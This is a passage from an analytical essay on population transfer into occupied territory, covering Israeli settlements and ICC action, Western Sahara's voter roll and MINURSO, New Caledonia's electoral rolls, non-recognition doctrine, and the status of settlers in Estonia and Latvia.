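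The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend measures to states. In September 2024, two months after the ICJ's second opinion, it demanded by 124 votes to 14 that Israel end its unlawful presence in the occupied territory within twelve months. It also called on states to stop importing settlement goods and asked Switzerland to convene the parties to the Fourth Geneva Convention. Switzerland cancelled that conference in March 2025 because the governments could not agree on a text. The deadline for Israel's withdrawal passed in September 2025, during the record year for settlement plans.

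Several governments have acted against individuals. JFJFP's *ICC Prosecutor seeks warrants for Ben-Gvir, Smotrich, other Israeli officials* lists eight countries that have barred Smotrich and Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, from entering: Slovenia, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Belgium, Spain and New Zealand. Britain has also sanctioned both men. These governments have mostly cited incitement to violence against Palestinians rather than the transfer of settlers as such. The American sanctions on violent settlers, which President Biden introduced in 2024 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office, were also mostly a response to violence. Officials who approve settlement homes without inciting violence have therefore been at much less risk of sanctions than violent settlers.

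Trade measures address the breach more directly. The EU denies settlement goods the tariff preferences it gives to goods from Israel and requires labels showing their origin. Slovenia and Spain went further in 2025 and banned such imports. Since settlement products are a small part of Israel's exports, even a complete European ban would cost the Israeli economy little, though it could ruin individual wineries or date farms. Western sanctions on Crimea are far broader, and the EU forbids its citizens to buy property or invest there. But they respond to the annexation, and would presumably be the same if no Russian civilians had moved in.

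### The International Criminal Court

In December 2019 Fatou Bensouda, then the ICC's prosecutor, announced that she had a reasonable basis to believe that Israeli officials had committed the war crime of transferring civilians into the West Bank. Her office opened an investigation in 2021. The court's public warrants against Israeli leaders, issued in November 2024, are for other alleged crimes. They accuse Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, of depriving people in Gaza of food and directing attacks against civilians (Schifrin, 2024, *War crimes court issues warrants for Netanyahu and former Israeli defense minister*).

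The prosecutor's office may have taken up settlement since then. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Bensouda's successor, Karim Khan, planned to seek warrants against Smotrich and Ben-Gvir and was investigating their role in expanding settlements. A year later Asem (2026) reported in *ICC prosecutor's office seeks arrest warrant for Israel's Smotrich* that the office had secretly applied for a warrant over crimes in the West Bank. Middle East Eye's *Israel's Bezalel Smotrich says ICC arrest warrant request is 'declaration of war'* dates the application to 2 April 2026 and lists persecution and apartheid among the charges. Karni and Liebermann of CNN reported that Smotrich suggested the request was a response to his expansion of the settlements.

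The ICC keeps such applications under seal. In May its spokeswoman denied that it had issued new warrants in the Palestinian case, The Jerusalem Post reported. As of early December 2026, therefore, nobody publicly faced a charge of transferring settlers, though a sealed charge may exist. Haberler's *Smotrich, yeni hükümetin kendisini Lahey'e teslim etmesinden endişe etti* (2026) reports that Smotrich nonetheless said he hoped the incoming government would not hand him over to The Hague.

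The ICC has used the Rome Statute's clause on settlement against the removal of people from occupied territory, which the clause also covers. In March 2023 it issued warrants, based partly on this clause, against Vladimir Putin and his commissioner for children's rights, Maria Lvova-Belova, for deporting children from occupied Ukraine. This case was easier to bring than one over settlement because each child is an identifiable victim. Sharvit Baruch found that the crime of settlement lacks such victims.

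ICC prosecutors also work under heavy pressure. *Surveillance and interference* (Abraham and Rapoport, 2024) describes a nine-year Israeli operation to monitor the court and Palestinian rights groups and thwart the investigation. According to *US prepares to sanction the ICC* (YAC News, 2026), the United States had sanctioned 13 ICC officials by September 2026 and was preparing sanctions on the court itself, which could cut it off from American banks and technology.

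### Why compliance is poor

Settlement is slow. Between 1990 and 2025 the settler population of the West Bank and East Jerusalem grew by about 16,000 a year, or 44 people a day, including births. An invasion happens on a particular date and foreign governments have to respond to it, but no single day of settlement growth seems worth a diplomatic crisis. If other states would impose serious sanctions over a sudden transfer of 100,000 people but not over 5,000, an occupier can move 5,000 a year and reach the same total in twenty years.

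The settlers also move by choice, often for a cheaper house or a shorter commute, so they have no reason to complain, unlike a family deported by soldiers. Ministries, banks, builders and buyers share responsibility. A foreign government that wants to punish someone has to single out a few of the many people who each did very little, or punish the whole country, which most governments are reluctant to do to a trading partner or ally.

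Delay also benefits the occupier, because the more people live in a settlement, the harder it is to move them, and negotiators come to treat the largest settlements as permanent. In April 2004 President George W. Bush wrote to the Israeli prime minister, Ariel Sharon, that a full return to the 1949 armistice lines was unrealistic, given "already existing major Israeli populations centers". Three months later the ICJ found the settlements unlawful. An Israeli planner who read both documents could reasonably have concluded that it was best to build quickly and wait.

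Domestic politics also discourages compliance. Israeli settlers vote, and they care about settlement more than almost any other voters do. The people who would gain from compliance are mostly Palestinians who cannot vote in Israeli national elections. A prime minister who stopped building would suffer politically within one term, while the ministers who started the programme have long since retired. In Northern Cyprus, many settlers have become citizens of the breakaway republic and vote there, which also gives politicians a reason to keep them.

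These reasons would apply to any occupier, so they explain why settlement is common. Other states object much more to some settlements than to others, and this difference has more to do with alliances and public attention.

### Has the rule at least prevented recognition?

Moving settlers into occupied territory has rarely won the occupier legal title to it. Only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, more than forty years after it declared independence. In March 2014 the General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, not to recognise any change in Crimea's status, and very few governments have accepted the annexation since. Hundreds of thousands of settlers live in the West Bank, but no government besides Israel's treats their presence as proof that the territory is Israeli.

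States probably refuse to recognise occupiers' territorial gains mainly because of the older rule against conquest. They refused to recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria long before Article 49(6) existed, and they would presumably have refused to recognise Crimea's annexation even if no Russians had moved there. The ban on settlement has the narrower effect of stopping settlers from strengthening the occupier's claim. In 2008, for example, the Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert proposed annexing about 6 percent of the West Bank, including the largest settlements, and giving the Palestinians land inside Israel in return. He would have had no reason to offer land in exchange if settlement had already made that territory Israeli.

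But governments can change their policies on recognition. The United States recognised Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's over Western Sahara in 2020. It also announced in 2019 that it no longer considered West Bank settlements unlawful in themselves. In George Mason University's *Israeli settlements in the West Bank do not violate international law*, Kontorovich argued that this had destroyed the international consensus. The Biden administration reversed the announcement on settlements in February 2024, but the recognition of Israel's sovereignty over the Golan Heights remained in place. The ICJ's opinion that July drew on decades of resolutions, which had never stopped settlement construction.

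## Whose claims count after a population has been changed?

When nobody stops a settlement programme, someone eventually has to decide whether the settlers may vote on the territory's future. If they may, the government that sent them can determine the result by sending enough of them. The usual remedy is to set a baseline date and limit the vote to people who belonged to the territory on that date, and usually their descendants, so that the number of later arrivals doesn't affect the result.

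A rule based on who belonged to the territory at an earlier date requires negotiators to agree on the date, officials to work out who belonged then, and someone to decide how to treat people born since. The UN spent most of the 1990s drawing up a voters' roll for Western Sahara on this principle but never held the vote. France held three independence votes in New Caledonia with a restricted roll, but its attempt in 2024 to widen a related roll set off the territory's deadliest violence since the 1980s.

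### The voters of Western Sahara

Spain took a census of its Saharan colony in 1974, while planning a referendum on self-determination there. It counted about 73,000 Sahrawis, the territory's traditionally nomadic people, and some 20,000 Europeans. (Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, gives 72,370 from a Spanish document of that year.) Morocco claimed the territory, opposed the vote and hoped the ICJ would support its claim. In October 1975 the ICJ found that some Saharan tribes had owed allegiance to the sultan of Morocco, but that this did not amount to sovereignty or displace the right of self-determination. On the same day King Hassan II called on Moroccans to march into the territory.

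Hilpold (2025), in *Furthering the Right to Self-Determination by EU Courts*, treats this "Green March" of over 350,000 people as the start of a population transfer that would make any later referendum meaningless. Most of the marchers soon went home and lasting settlement came later, but much of the original population fled the war that began that winter. Human Rights Watch's *Keeping It Secret* (1995) puts the number who fled to Algeria at over 100,000. That is more people than Spain had counted in the whole territory, so either the baseline census missed many nomads or the refugee figure is too high.

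In 1988 Morocco and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, accepted a UN plan for a referendum in which Sahrawis would choose between independence and integration into Morocco. The UN would use a census to determine who could vote, and since Spain had taken that census in 1974, a year before the Green March, Moroccan settlers would have had no vote. The Security Council approved the plan in April 1991 and created a mission, MINURSO, to organise the referendum, scheduled for January 1992.

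Polisario wanted the roll to follow the census closely. Morocco replied that the census had missed many Sahrawis, including families who fled north in 1958 after Spanish and French troops crushed an uprising, and that membership of a Saharan tribe mattered more than having been counted by Spanish officials in 1974. Both arguments had merit, and each side wanted the roll that suited it, since people who had lived in Morocco for decades were more likely to vote for integration. In December 1991 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, proposed criteria closer to Morocco's. Besides people in the census and their immediate families, the roll would admit people whose Sahrawi fathers were born in the territory, and members of Saharan tribes who had lived there for six years in a row, or twelve years on and off, before December 1974. Officials now had to establish people's ancestry as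 well as who had been in the territory in 1974.

The UN also let the two sides hand out and submit the application forms. Morocco submitted 180,000 applications, 100,000 of them for people living outside the territory, and Polisario submitted 40,000. Together, that was three times the number of people in the census. Members of the UN's identification commission told Human Rights Watch that many of Morocco's applicants had no documents, did not know the region's tribal structure and had clearly memorised their answers. In 1991 Morocco had also moved 40,000 people it described as Sahrawis into the territory, although under the plan nobody could come in to vote until the UN had found them eligible. They lived in guarded tent cities. Moroccan security forces in Laayoune, the capital, stopped some Sahrawis who wanted to apply on their own from reaching the UN office. UN officials said that both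 sides had been obstructive, but Human Rights Watch held Morocco responsible for most of the damage.

Few nomads had papers, so the commission relied heavily on tribal elders, who listened to each applicant and said whether they knew the family. The interviews began in 1994, stopped in 1996 and resumed the following year, after the former US secretary of state James Baker brokered an agreement. MINURSO published these results:

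| Applicants | Interviewed | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tribes (list of July 1999) | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% |
| Three disputed tribal groupings (end of 1999) | 51,220 | 2,130 | 4% |
| Total | 198,469 | 86,381 | 44% |

By the end of November 1999 the commission had interviewed 42,774 applicants from the disputed groupings, according to a United Nations report. Of these, 33,002 lived in Morocco and 8,371 in the territory itself. The final roll looks plausible. If the 73,000 people in the census had increased by 3 percent a year, there would have been about 153,000 by 1999, perhaps half of them adults. The accepted total is a little higher than that estimate of adults, as one would expect with the wider criteria.

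However, the commission received 79,000 appeals against the July list in six weeks. It had rejected only about 63,000 people, so thousands of the appeals must have come from people objecting to someone else's inclusion or from people it had never interviewed. The number of appeals eventually passed 130,000. Human Rights Watch had warned in 1995 that appeals could become "a virtual repetition of the entire identification process", and the first round had taken five years.

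In 2000 the Security Council backed a plan for Baker to look for another way to resolve the dispute, a later United Nations report recounts. Morocco still complained that the UN had left out some 7,000 applicants, and said it would not take part if any eligible Sahrawi was denied a vote, Yabiladi reports. No roll could have met that condition to Morocco's satisfaction. But the prospect of a Moroccan defeat was probably a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. The roll was close enough to the census population that independence could well have won, and the UN had no means of making Morocco, which held most of the territory, accept that result.

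Baker then tried changing the baseline with a 2001 proposal to let anyone who had lived in the territory for a year vote on its final status, but Polisario rejected it. In 2003 he suggested giving the vote to the people on the UN's list, the refugees in Algeria, and everyone who had lived in the territory continuously since the end of 1999. Moroccan settlers would probably have been the majority of voters. Polisario accepted anyway, but Morocco refused because independence was still one of the options and the government was apparently not sure how its own settlers would vote.

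### A people and a population

The EU's highest court considered who speaks for Western Sahara in two cases about agreements the EU concluded with Morocco in 2019, one on fishing rights and the other on tariffs for farm produce. Both agreements expressly covered Western Sahara, and Polisario asked the EU's courts to annul them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), delivered in the fisheries case on 4 October 2024, sets out the reasoning the court applied in both cases.

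The court began from the rule that a treaty cannot create rights or duties for a third party without that party's consent. In 2016 it had held that the people of Western Sahara is a third party to agreements between the EU and Morocco. An agreement that applies to its territory therefore needs its consent, whether it would be harmed or benefit. The European Commission believed it had met this requirement in 2019 by consulting politicians and business groups in Western Sahara and Morocco. Those who took part were clearly in favour, but Polisario had refused to participate.

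The EU Court held that the Commission had consulted the wrong group. Polisario's representative had told the judges, without dispute, that there were about 500,000 Sahrawis, with roughly half living in refugee camps in Algeria, a quarter in the Moroccan-controlled part of the territory, and a quarter elsewhere. The Commission estimated that only 25 percent of the territory's current inhabitants were of Sahrawi origin. The court held that the right of self-determination belongs to the people of the territory, not to its population in general. Since most of the inhabitants do not belong to that people, most of whom live in exile, the inhabitants' approval could not count as the people's consent.

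In effect, the court applied a baseline without naming a date, because neither the Sahrawis' flight nor the arrival of Moroccans had changed who holds the right. Pelliconi and Odermatt (2024) welcome this in *Benefit v Consent* and point out that it matters well beyond trade, since a dispute over who belongs to the people held up the referendum.

The court then made consent easier to establish. A lower court had required the people's express consent, but the judges held that consent may be presumed on two conditions. The agreement must impose no legal obligations on the people, and they must receive a "specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit" from the territory's natural resources, in proportion to how heavily those resources are exploited. The exploitation must also be sustainable, with regular checks that the people receive the benefit. If an agreement meets these conditions,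 a movement like Polisario cannot rebut the presumption just by objecting. It would have to show that the benefits or the checks fall short.

The 2019 agreements clearly failed the test. The EU paid the fisheries money to the Moroccan authorities, and the agreement treated Moroccan and Saharan waters as one zone, so nobody could tell what share of the proceeds was due to the Sahrawis. The fisheries decision had already expired in July 2023, according to the court's press release, *the 2019 EU-Morocco trade agreements regarding fisheries and agricultural products* (2024). The judges let the tariff decision stay in effect for another year to avoid serious damage to the EU's foreign relations. In a separate judgment that day, they ruled that melons and tomatoes from the territory must be labelled with Western Sahara alone as their origin.

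Pelliconi and Odermatt argue that treating benefit as a substitute for consent makes consent meaningless. The Sahrawis might prefer to leave their fish in the sea, or refuse a profitable agreement because it strengthens Morocco's hold on the territory. This criticism seems right. The test is also in tension with the court's own case law, which requires a people's consent even to a treaty that benefits it, so the benefit can hardly prove that the people consented. The test has a practical advantage, because half a million people scattered between camps, an occupied territory and other countries have no easy way to approve a fishing agreement. But the court had accepted that Polisario could sue in the people's interest, so it is odd that Polisario's clear refusal counts for so little.

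Hilpold admires the judgments but finds the legal basis of the benefit test unclear. He is more critical of Tamara Ćapeta, the advocate general who advised the court. She regarded Morocco as the territory's de facto administering power, able to consent on its behalf, and would have asked whether the agreements benefited the *inhabitants*. Under that test, a cannery that employed only Moroccan settlers could have helped to justify an agreement made without the Sahrawis' consent.

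The judges accepted that an agreement which benefits the people may benefit other inhabitants too. Hilpold approves, because settlers may not know they are part of a government's plan, and the next generation is "in any case without guilt". Pelliconi and Odermatt see an inherent conflict between the occupier's citizens and a people that wants to be free of the occupation. Both views can be right about different decisions, since a Sahrawi and a Moroccan who work on the same boat may want the same fishing agreement but disagree about independence.

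In October 2025, as the court's one-year extension ran out, the EU and Morocco agreed to restore the tariff preferences, with promises of spending that would reach Sahrawis, including those in the camps. The EU thus tried to meet the benefit test rather than ask the Sahrawis for their consent.

### Resolution 2797 and the end of MINURSO

Morocco maintains that the territory has always been Moroccan and that only the extent of its self-government is left to discuss. In 2007 it proposed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, to be confirmed in a referendum of the "populations concerned". The plural "populations" could allow the settlers to vote, and independence would not be an option on the ballot.

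On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which took this proposal as the basis for negotiations. Eleven members voted for it, Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not take part. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, notes that the resolution did not mention a referendum. It still called for a solution that provides for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara. The Council therefore stopped insisting on a referendum without formally giving up the people's right to self-determination.

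A year later the United States tried to go further. Its draft resolution described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as "the only feasible solution" and would have replaced MINURSO by the end of April 2027 with a political mission that did not have the task of preparing for a referendum. Eleven members voted for the draft on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the existing mandate for a year, but three members voted in favour, eleven abstained and the United States voted against, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). MINURSO's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years.

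The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination, according to allAfrica's *UN 'Stands Ready' to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts As Minurso Mission Ends* (2026). His envoy, Staffan de Mistura, remains in post, but Morocco's royal palace declared the UN political process suspended. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, mocked members for defending a referendum that the UN "hasn't even been preparing to hold for decades", as quoted in allAfrica's *UN Confirms Start of Process to Wind Up Western Sahara Mission* (2026). He was right that the UN had not been preparing one. The people defined by the 1974 census formally retains its right to self-determination, but since November 2026 no UN mission has been responsible for organising a vote.

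### New Caledonia's three electoral rolls

France and New Caledonia's main parties, for and against independence, signed the Nouméa Accord in May 1998. It led to three electoral rolls. All adult French citizens living in the territory can vote in French presidential and parliamentary elections and for their local council. To vote in the referendums on independence, people who had moved there generally needed twenty years' residence by the end of 2014. Voting for the three provincial assemblies, which supply the members of the territory's Congress, required ten years' residence.

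The parties disagreed about whether newcomers could join the provincial roll after ten years of residence. In 1999 France's Constitutional Council decided that they could. Independence supporters objected that this was not what they had signed, and in 2007 France amended its constitution to freeze the roll. With few exceptions, people who had arrived after November 1998 could then not vote in provincial elections however long they stayed, and neither could their children.

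For Western Sahara, the UN chose a census that predated Moroccan settlement, but the dates in the Nouméa Accord came well after the nickel boom and Messmer's 1972 letter, so most of the people whom France had hoped would outvote the Kanak could vote. Kanak leaders had accepted this in principle in 1983, at talks in Nainville-les-Roches near Paris, where they agreed that other communities with historical roots in the territory could share in its self-determination. The baseline was a bargain in which the Kanak gave up the claim to decide alone and France, in return, would stop later arrivals from diluting their vote any further.

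The restricted roll did not produce a majority for independence. In 2018, 56.7 percent voted against it. In 2020, 53.3 percent did, a margin of just under 10,000 votes. Most Kanak boycotted the third referendum in December 2021, after France refused to postpone it while families were mourning Covid-19 deaths. Of those who voted, 96.5 percent chose to stay French.

The European Court of Human Rights considered New Caledonia's provincial electoral roll in *Py v. France* (2005). The applicant, a Frenchman who had moved to the territory in 1995, could not vote for its Congress because he lacked ten years' residence. The judges accepted the aim of preventing recent arrivals without firm ties to New Caledonia from swinging its elections. They thought ten years might look disproportionate, but the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. They found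 no violation, given New Caledonia's violent recent history and transitional status.

That judgment gives less support to the roll today. It concerned a rule that let newcomers vote after ten years, and two years after the judgment France replaced that rule with one that excluded them permanently. The judges also relied on the arrangement being temporary, and the referendums the Accord provided for are over. The share of the territory's voters who cannot vote in provincial elections has also grown, from about 7.5 percent in 1999 to 19.3 percent, or 42,596 people, in 2023. In December 2023 the Conseil d'État, which advises the French government on draft laws, warned that the restrictions departed further from equal suffrage as time passed.

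The government then proposed to let anyone with ten years' residence vote, which would have added about 25,000 people to a roll of around 178,000. Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 while the National Assembly was debating the bill, which it passed the following night. Fourteen people died, and the damage exceeded two billion euros. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the reform in June, and his government dropped it that autumn. The residents whom the reform would have enfranchised had a reasonable complaint, but the Kanak saw France as going back on its side of the bargain while keeping what it had gained from theirs.

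In July 2025 negotiators from both camps signed an agreement at Bougival, outside Paris. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality, and opened the provincial electoral roll to people who were born in the territory or had lived there for fifteen years. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, disowned its delegates' signatures a month later. By June 2026 talks on the territory's future had reached an impasse, according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *découvrez les 24 listes qui se présentent au scrutin du 28 juin* (2026).

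France settled for a smaller change in time for the provincial elections on 28 June, the first in seven years. Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *où les 10 575 natifs vont-ils voter ?* (2026) reports that the French parliament opened the roll to people born in New Caledonia on 20 May and that the Constitutional Council upheld the law on 28 May. Of these people, 10,519 enrolled. One told a reporter for Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026) that they had shouted for joy when they found their name on the list. Those who enrolled made up about 5 percent of the roll, which Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *plus de 192 000 électeurs sont appelés aux urnes* (2026) put provisionally at 192,552.

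Birthplace was a less divisive test than residence because it did little to change the balance between the communities. By the official estimate, 39 percent of the people it added have Kanak customary status, close to the Kanak share of the whole population. The frozen roll therefore seems to have excluded thousands of the people it was supposed to protect, presumably because they or their parents had never registered. Over a longer period, though, the birthplace test gives settlers' children a vote when they turn eighteen, so it only delays the effect of settlement by a generation.

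### What non-recognition requires

Election officials can use a baseline date to decide whom to register. Foreign governments face a similar problem when they sign treaties or trade with a territory, and the rule for them is non-recognition. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, when a state seriously breaches one of the most basic rules of international law, other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

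The ICJ's 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory explains what this means in practice. Other states must not recognise changes in the territory's makeup that the two sides have not negotiated, and must distinguish in their dealings between Israel and the territory it occupies. They must not make treaties with Israel that treat it as acting for the territory, or economic agreements about the territory that may entrench Israel's presence there. They must also take steps to prevent trade and investment, including by private companies, that help to maintain the situation.

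A foreign ministry that refuses to recognise a change in population can still accept that 700,000 settlers exist. It refuses to treat their presence as evidence of title, or their approval as the consent of the people whose land it is. The EU Court did this when it discounted the Commission's consultation, though it relied on the law of treaties and not on non-recognition. Pelliconi and Odermatt criticise it for leaving out non-recognition, which in their view would require the EU to abandon every economic agreement about occupied territory. The ICJ's wording is somewhat narrower, since it covers agreements that "may entrench" an unlawful presence. A fisheries treaty that pays the Moroccan government would very probably qualify, while an agreement that paid only Sahrawi refugees might not.

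The doctrine of non-recognition also has a humanitarian limit. In 1971 the ICJ advised that states must not recognise South Africa's rule over Namibia but should still accept acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring these would hurt only the inhabitants. A settler's child therefore has a valid birth certificate, but it doesn't make the child a member of the people that decides the territory's status, nor does it determine whether the child may stay there.

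In principle, the exception for negotiated changes lets a people give up part of its claim in exchange for something it values more, as the Kanak did in 1983. But the exception is risky because it depends on the people being free to refuse. If the Security Council tells Polisario to negotiate on the basis of Moroccan sovereignty, while Morocco holds most of the territory, an agreement might do little more than ratify the change that other states were supposed not to recognise.

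### Which date, and for how long?

The obvious baseline for deciding whose claims count is the last date before the contested policy began. For Western Sahara, that is 1974 or very close to it. For New Caledonia, it would be before France annexed the islands in 1853, and only the Kanak would vote. In Kirkuk, Kurdish politicians have preferred the 1957 census, which predates the Baath regime, but many of the Arabs who arrived later have grandchildren there. Where settlement is old, historical records can't determine which date to use, and the parties have to negotiate it.

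The cut-off date for voting eligibility should already have passed when it is announced. If a government learns that everyone living in a territory next January will have a vote, it has months to move people in, much as Morocco seems to have tried to do in 1991. The Nouméa Accord avoided this in 1998 by requiring twenty years' residence by 2014, so to qualify through residence, people had to have arrived by 1994, four years before the agreement.

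Basing eligibility on a past date makes proof harder. People can prove residence with payslips and school records, but once the original residents have died, their descendants have to prove their ancestry. In Western Sahara, that meant relying on elders whom both sides wanted to influence. Ancestry rules can also look like racial ones. Guam, a US territory in the Pacific, planned a vote on its status for people who became American citizens under a 1950 law, most of them indigenous Chamorro, and for their descendants. In 2019 a US appeals court blocked the plan, holding that it used ancestry as a proxy for race. Guam's law did not mention race, and Guam could argue that it identified a colonised people by the date on which Congress made them citizens. But the more a voter roll depends on descent, the harder it is to distinguish a colonised people from a racial group.

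This problem gets worse with time. A Sahrawi who was eighteen at the time of the Spanish census is now seventy. Most of the people who would vote today were born later, many of them in Algerian camps, and have never seen the territory. A Moroccan shopkeeper born in Laayoune in 1985 would have no vote, though the result would affect the shopkeeper far more than a Sahrawi who has settled in Spain. The best reply is that the refugees are absent because of the original wrong, and that if their claim faded as they died, any occupier could win by waiting.

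One way to reduce the unfairness is to restrict only the vote on a territory's status and let all long-term residents vote in ordinary elections. It is reasonable to ask someone to sit out one referendum, but not to pay taxes for forty years to an assembly they can never vote for. The Nouméa Accord comes close to this arrangement, but a dispute arose over the intermediate roll, which is used to elect the Congress. The Congress governs much of daily life, from taxation to labour law, but it could also call the later referendums on independence, so each camp believed that changing its electorate would change the territory's future.

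The reason for the delay should matter too. In *Py* the judges tolerated the exclusion partly because it was temporary, which suggests that it becomes harder to defend each year. But Morocco did much to prevent the Saharan referendum, and it would be perverse to let the 1974 baseline lapse because its obstruction had lasted so long. France held the votes it had promised, although the last one settled little, so the case for a permanent freeze in New Caledonia is weaker.

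## What happens to settlers when unlawful rule ends?

A baseline date determines who may vote on a territory's future, but the people it excludes still live there after the vote. Estonia faced this problem in 1991, when it regained independence after half a century of mostly Soviet rule. About a third of its residents had moved there from elsewhere in the Soviet Union since 1940 or descended from people who had. Sending them away would have reversed the change in the country's makeup but would also have uprooted hundreds of thousands of people who had broken no law by moving, many of them born in Estonia.

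A government that takes over after unlawful rule has to decide whether settlers may stay, become citizens, keep their homes and vote. It can grant some of these rights and refuse others. In the mid-1990s, a typical factory worker from Russia living in Tallinn could stay, buy the Soviet-built flat the family rented and vote for the city council, but was not an Estonian citizen and could not vote for parliament.

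### Do the settlers have to leave?

In its 2024 opinion, the International Court of Justice said Israel must evacuate "all settlers from existing settlements" in the West Bank and East Jerusalem. It applied the general rule that a state which breaks international law must, as far as possible, restore the situation that would have existed without the breach. Israel must therefore also return seized land and let displaced Palestinians come back. It may pay compensation instead only if restitution proves "materially impossible". The Court made no exception for settlers born there and did not discuss their rights. But it was describing Israel's obligations, and a future Palestinian government would presumably be free to let some settlers stay as ordinary residents.

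Eugene Kontorovich had long denied that such a duty exists. In *Remedies for Settlements* (2009), an Opinio Juris blog post with replies from other lawyers, he pointed out that the Geneva Conventions do not name removal as the remedy for a breach of Article 49(6). He also noted that James Baker's plan for Western Sahara would have let Moroccan settlers stay and vote. He argued that if unlawful rule made everyone who arrived under it removable, Israel could have deported every Jordanian who had moved to the West Bank before 1967, along with their children born there, which nobody ever proposed.

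A commenter named Marko replied that restitution addresses one wrong, the state's policy of moving people in, and does not require restoring everything else to how it was in 1967. He thought peace plans were weak evidence of the law, because a party with little bargaining power often accepts less than the law entitles it to. He conceded to Kontorovich that, under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state need not restore the earlier situation if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The ICJ mentioned only impossibility, which is a much harder test to meet.

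Kontorovich added in a later survey of occupations, summarised on The Volokh Conspiracy, that neither international political bodies nor the new governments of formerly occupied territories had ever endorsed removing settlers. This is too strong, because the Security Council called on Israel to dismantle its existing settlements in Resolution 465 (1980). The claim is closer to the truth outside Israel's case, but most of the occupations he studied had not ended, so few new governments had needed to decide whether settlers could stay. In a later counterexample, Azerbaijan insisted that the Armenians who had settled in Lachin leave when it took back the town in August 2022.

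The lawyers on Opinio Juris also disagreed about settlers' children. Marko saw no reason to treat them differently from their parents, since none of the settlers had committed an international wrong. If a couple moves into an apartment illegally and then has a baby, he argued, the baby has no better right to the apartment than they do. Another commenter, Peter, compared the settlers' children to illegal immigrants' children in the United States, who may stay. Marko answered that the immigrants' children may stay because American law makes them citizens at birth, and that no similar rule covers settlements.

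People who grew up in a place usually lose more by leaving it than people who arrived as adults, and human rights law takes that loss into account, even though birth makes no difference to anyone's guilt. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, including the relationships a person has built up in a country. A government may interfere with these if it has a good enough reason and the interference is proportionate, but proportionality is harder to show when the person has lived there for a long time.

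In 2003, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Latvia had violated the right to private life of Tatjana Slivenko and her daughter. Latvia had ordered them to leave with Slivenko's husband, a retired Soviet officer, under a treaty on the withdrawal of Russian troops. Slivenko had lived in Latvia since she was a month old, and her daughter was born there. According to the Statelessness Case Law Database's *Slivenko v. Latvia*, the court ruled against Latvia because the authorities had not considered the women's individual circumstances. The dissenting judges, in an opinion available on Lexploria, wrote that one of the majority's reasons was that the women had personal, social and economic ties in Latvia that did not depend on being an officer's relatives. The ruling did not question the army's withdrawal.

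In a summary of her chapter *The effect of transition on settlers implanted by illegal regimes*, Yael Ronen (2011) gives two main reasons why people call for settlers to be expelled when an illegal regime ends. They resent the settlers as representatives of the old regime, and they fear that the state that sent the settlers will use them to keep dominating the territory. Resentment is a poor reason to remove anyone. The fear is more reasonable, but it justifies removing someone only if taking away their vote or public post would not be enough.

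In the abstract of *International Human Rights Aspects of Repatriating Israeli Settlers from the West Bank*, Ronen (2020) argues that repatriating settlers under an agreement with the Palestinians may restrict several of the settlers' rights but would not generally violate them, despite the hardship. This is compatible with the Slivenko judgment. An Israeli family from the West Bank would move an hour or two away, to a country where its members are citizens and speak the language, whereas Latvia was sending the Slivenkos away from the country where they had spent most of their lives.

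Israel has evacuated its settlers twice. It dismantled 18 settlements in Sinai by April 1982, under its peace treaty with Egypt, and in August 2005 it removed all 21 of its settlements in Gaza and four in the northern West Bank. About 8,500 people lived in the Gaza settlements. Many left before the deadline, and tens of thousands of soldiers and police officers removed the rest in about a week. In June 2005 the Israeli Supreme Court had upheld the withdrawal plan by ten votes to one. The court accepted that the evacuation infringed the settlers' rights, including their property rights, but found it proportionate because Israel was compensating them and had only held the territory temporarily.

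Some of the Gaza settlements dated from the early 1970s, so thirty years of residence did not make evacuation impossible. It was feasible because the settlers were few, their own government wanted them out and they had somewhere to go. The West Bank outside East Jerusalem now has more than sixty times as many settlers as Gaza had. In 2023, however, the Knesset repealed the ban on Israelis living at the four West Bank sites that Israel had also evacuated, and in 2025 the government approved new settlements at all of them.

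The question of whether to remove settlers hardly arose in East Timor, because most of them left before or during the violence of 1999. Indonesia had invaded the territory in 1975, and tens of thousands of Indonesians had moved there by 1999. In August that year, 78.5 percent of voters chose independence in a UN referendum, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the country. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a new government has to tolerate settlers, but it shows that they may leave quickly if the power that protected them withdraws.

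### Citizenship and the national vote

The usual rule on nationality would have favoured the Soviet-era settlers. Al-Khasawneh's final report quotes the international lawyer Ian Brownlie, who found overwhelming evidence that when sovereignty over a territory changes, its population takes the new sovereign's nationality. The report concludes that a new state's freedom to choose its citizens is limited. Estonia and Latvia avoided this rule by denying that they were new states. In their view, the Soviet Union had occupied the republics of 1940 without ending their legal existence, so the citizens of those republics were still citizens and only needed their passports restored.

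According to Järve and Poleshchuk's *Report on Citizenship Law* (2019), ethnic minorities in Estonia grew from around 10 percent of the population in 1940 to 38.5 percent in 1989. In February 1992 the legislature brought back the citizenship law of 1938, which recognised as citizens everyone who had held citizenship before 16 June 1940, the day of the Soviet ultimatum, and their descendants. Everyone else had to naturalise, which required a language test and a period of residence that could start no earlier than March 1990, and nobody could naturalise before March 1993.

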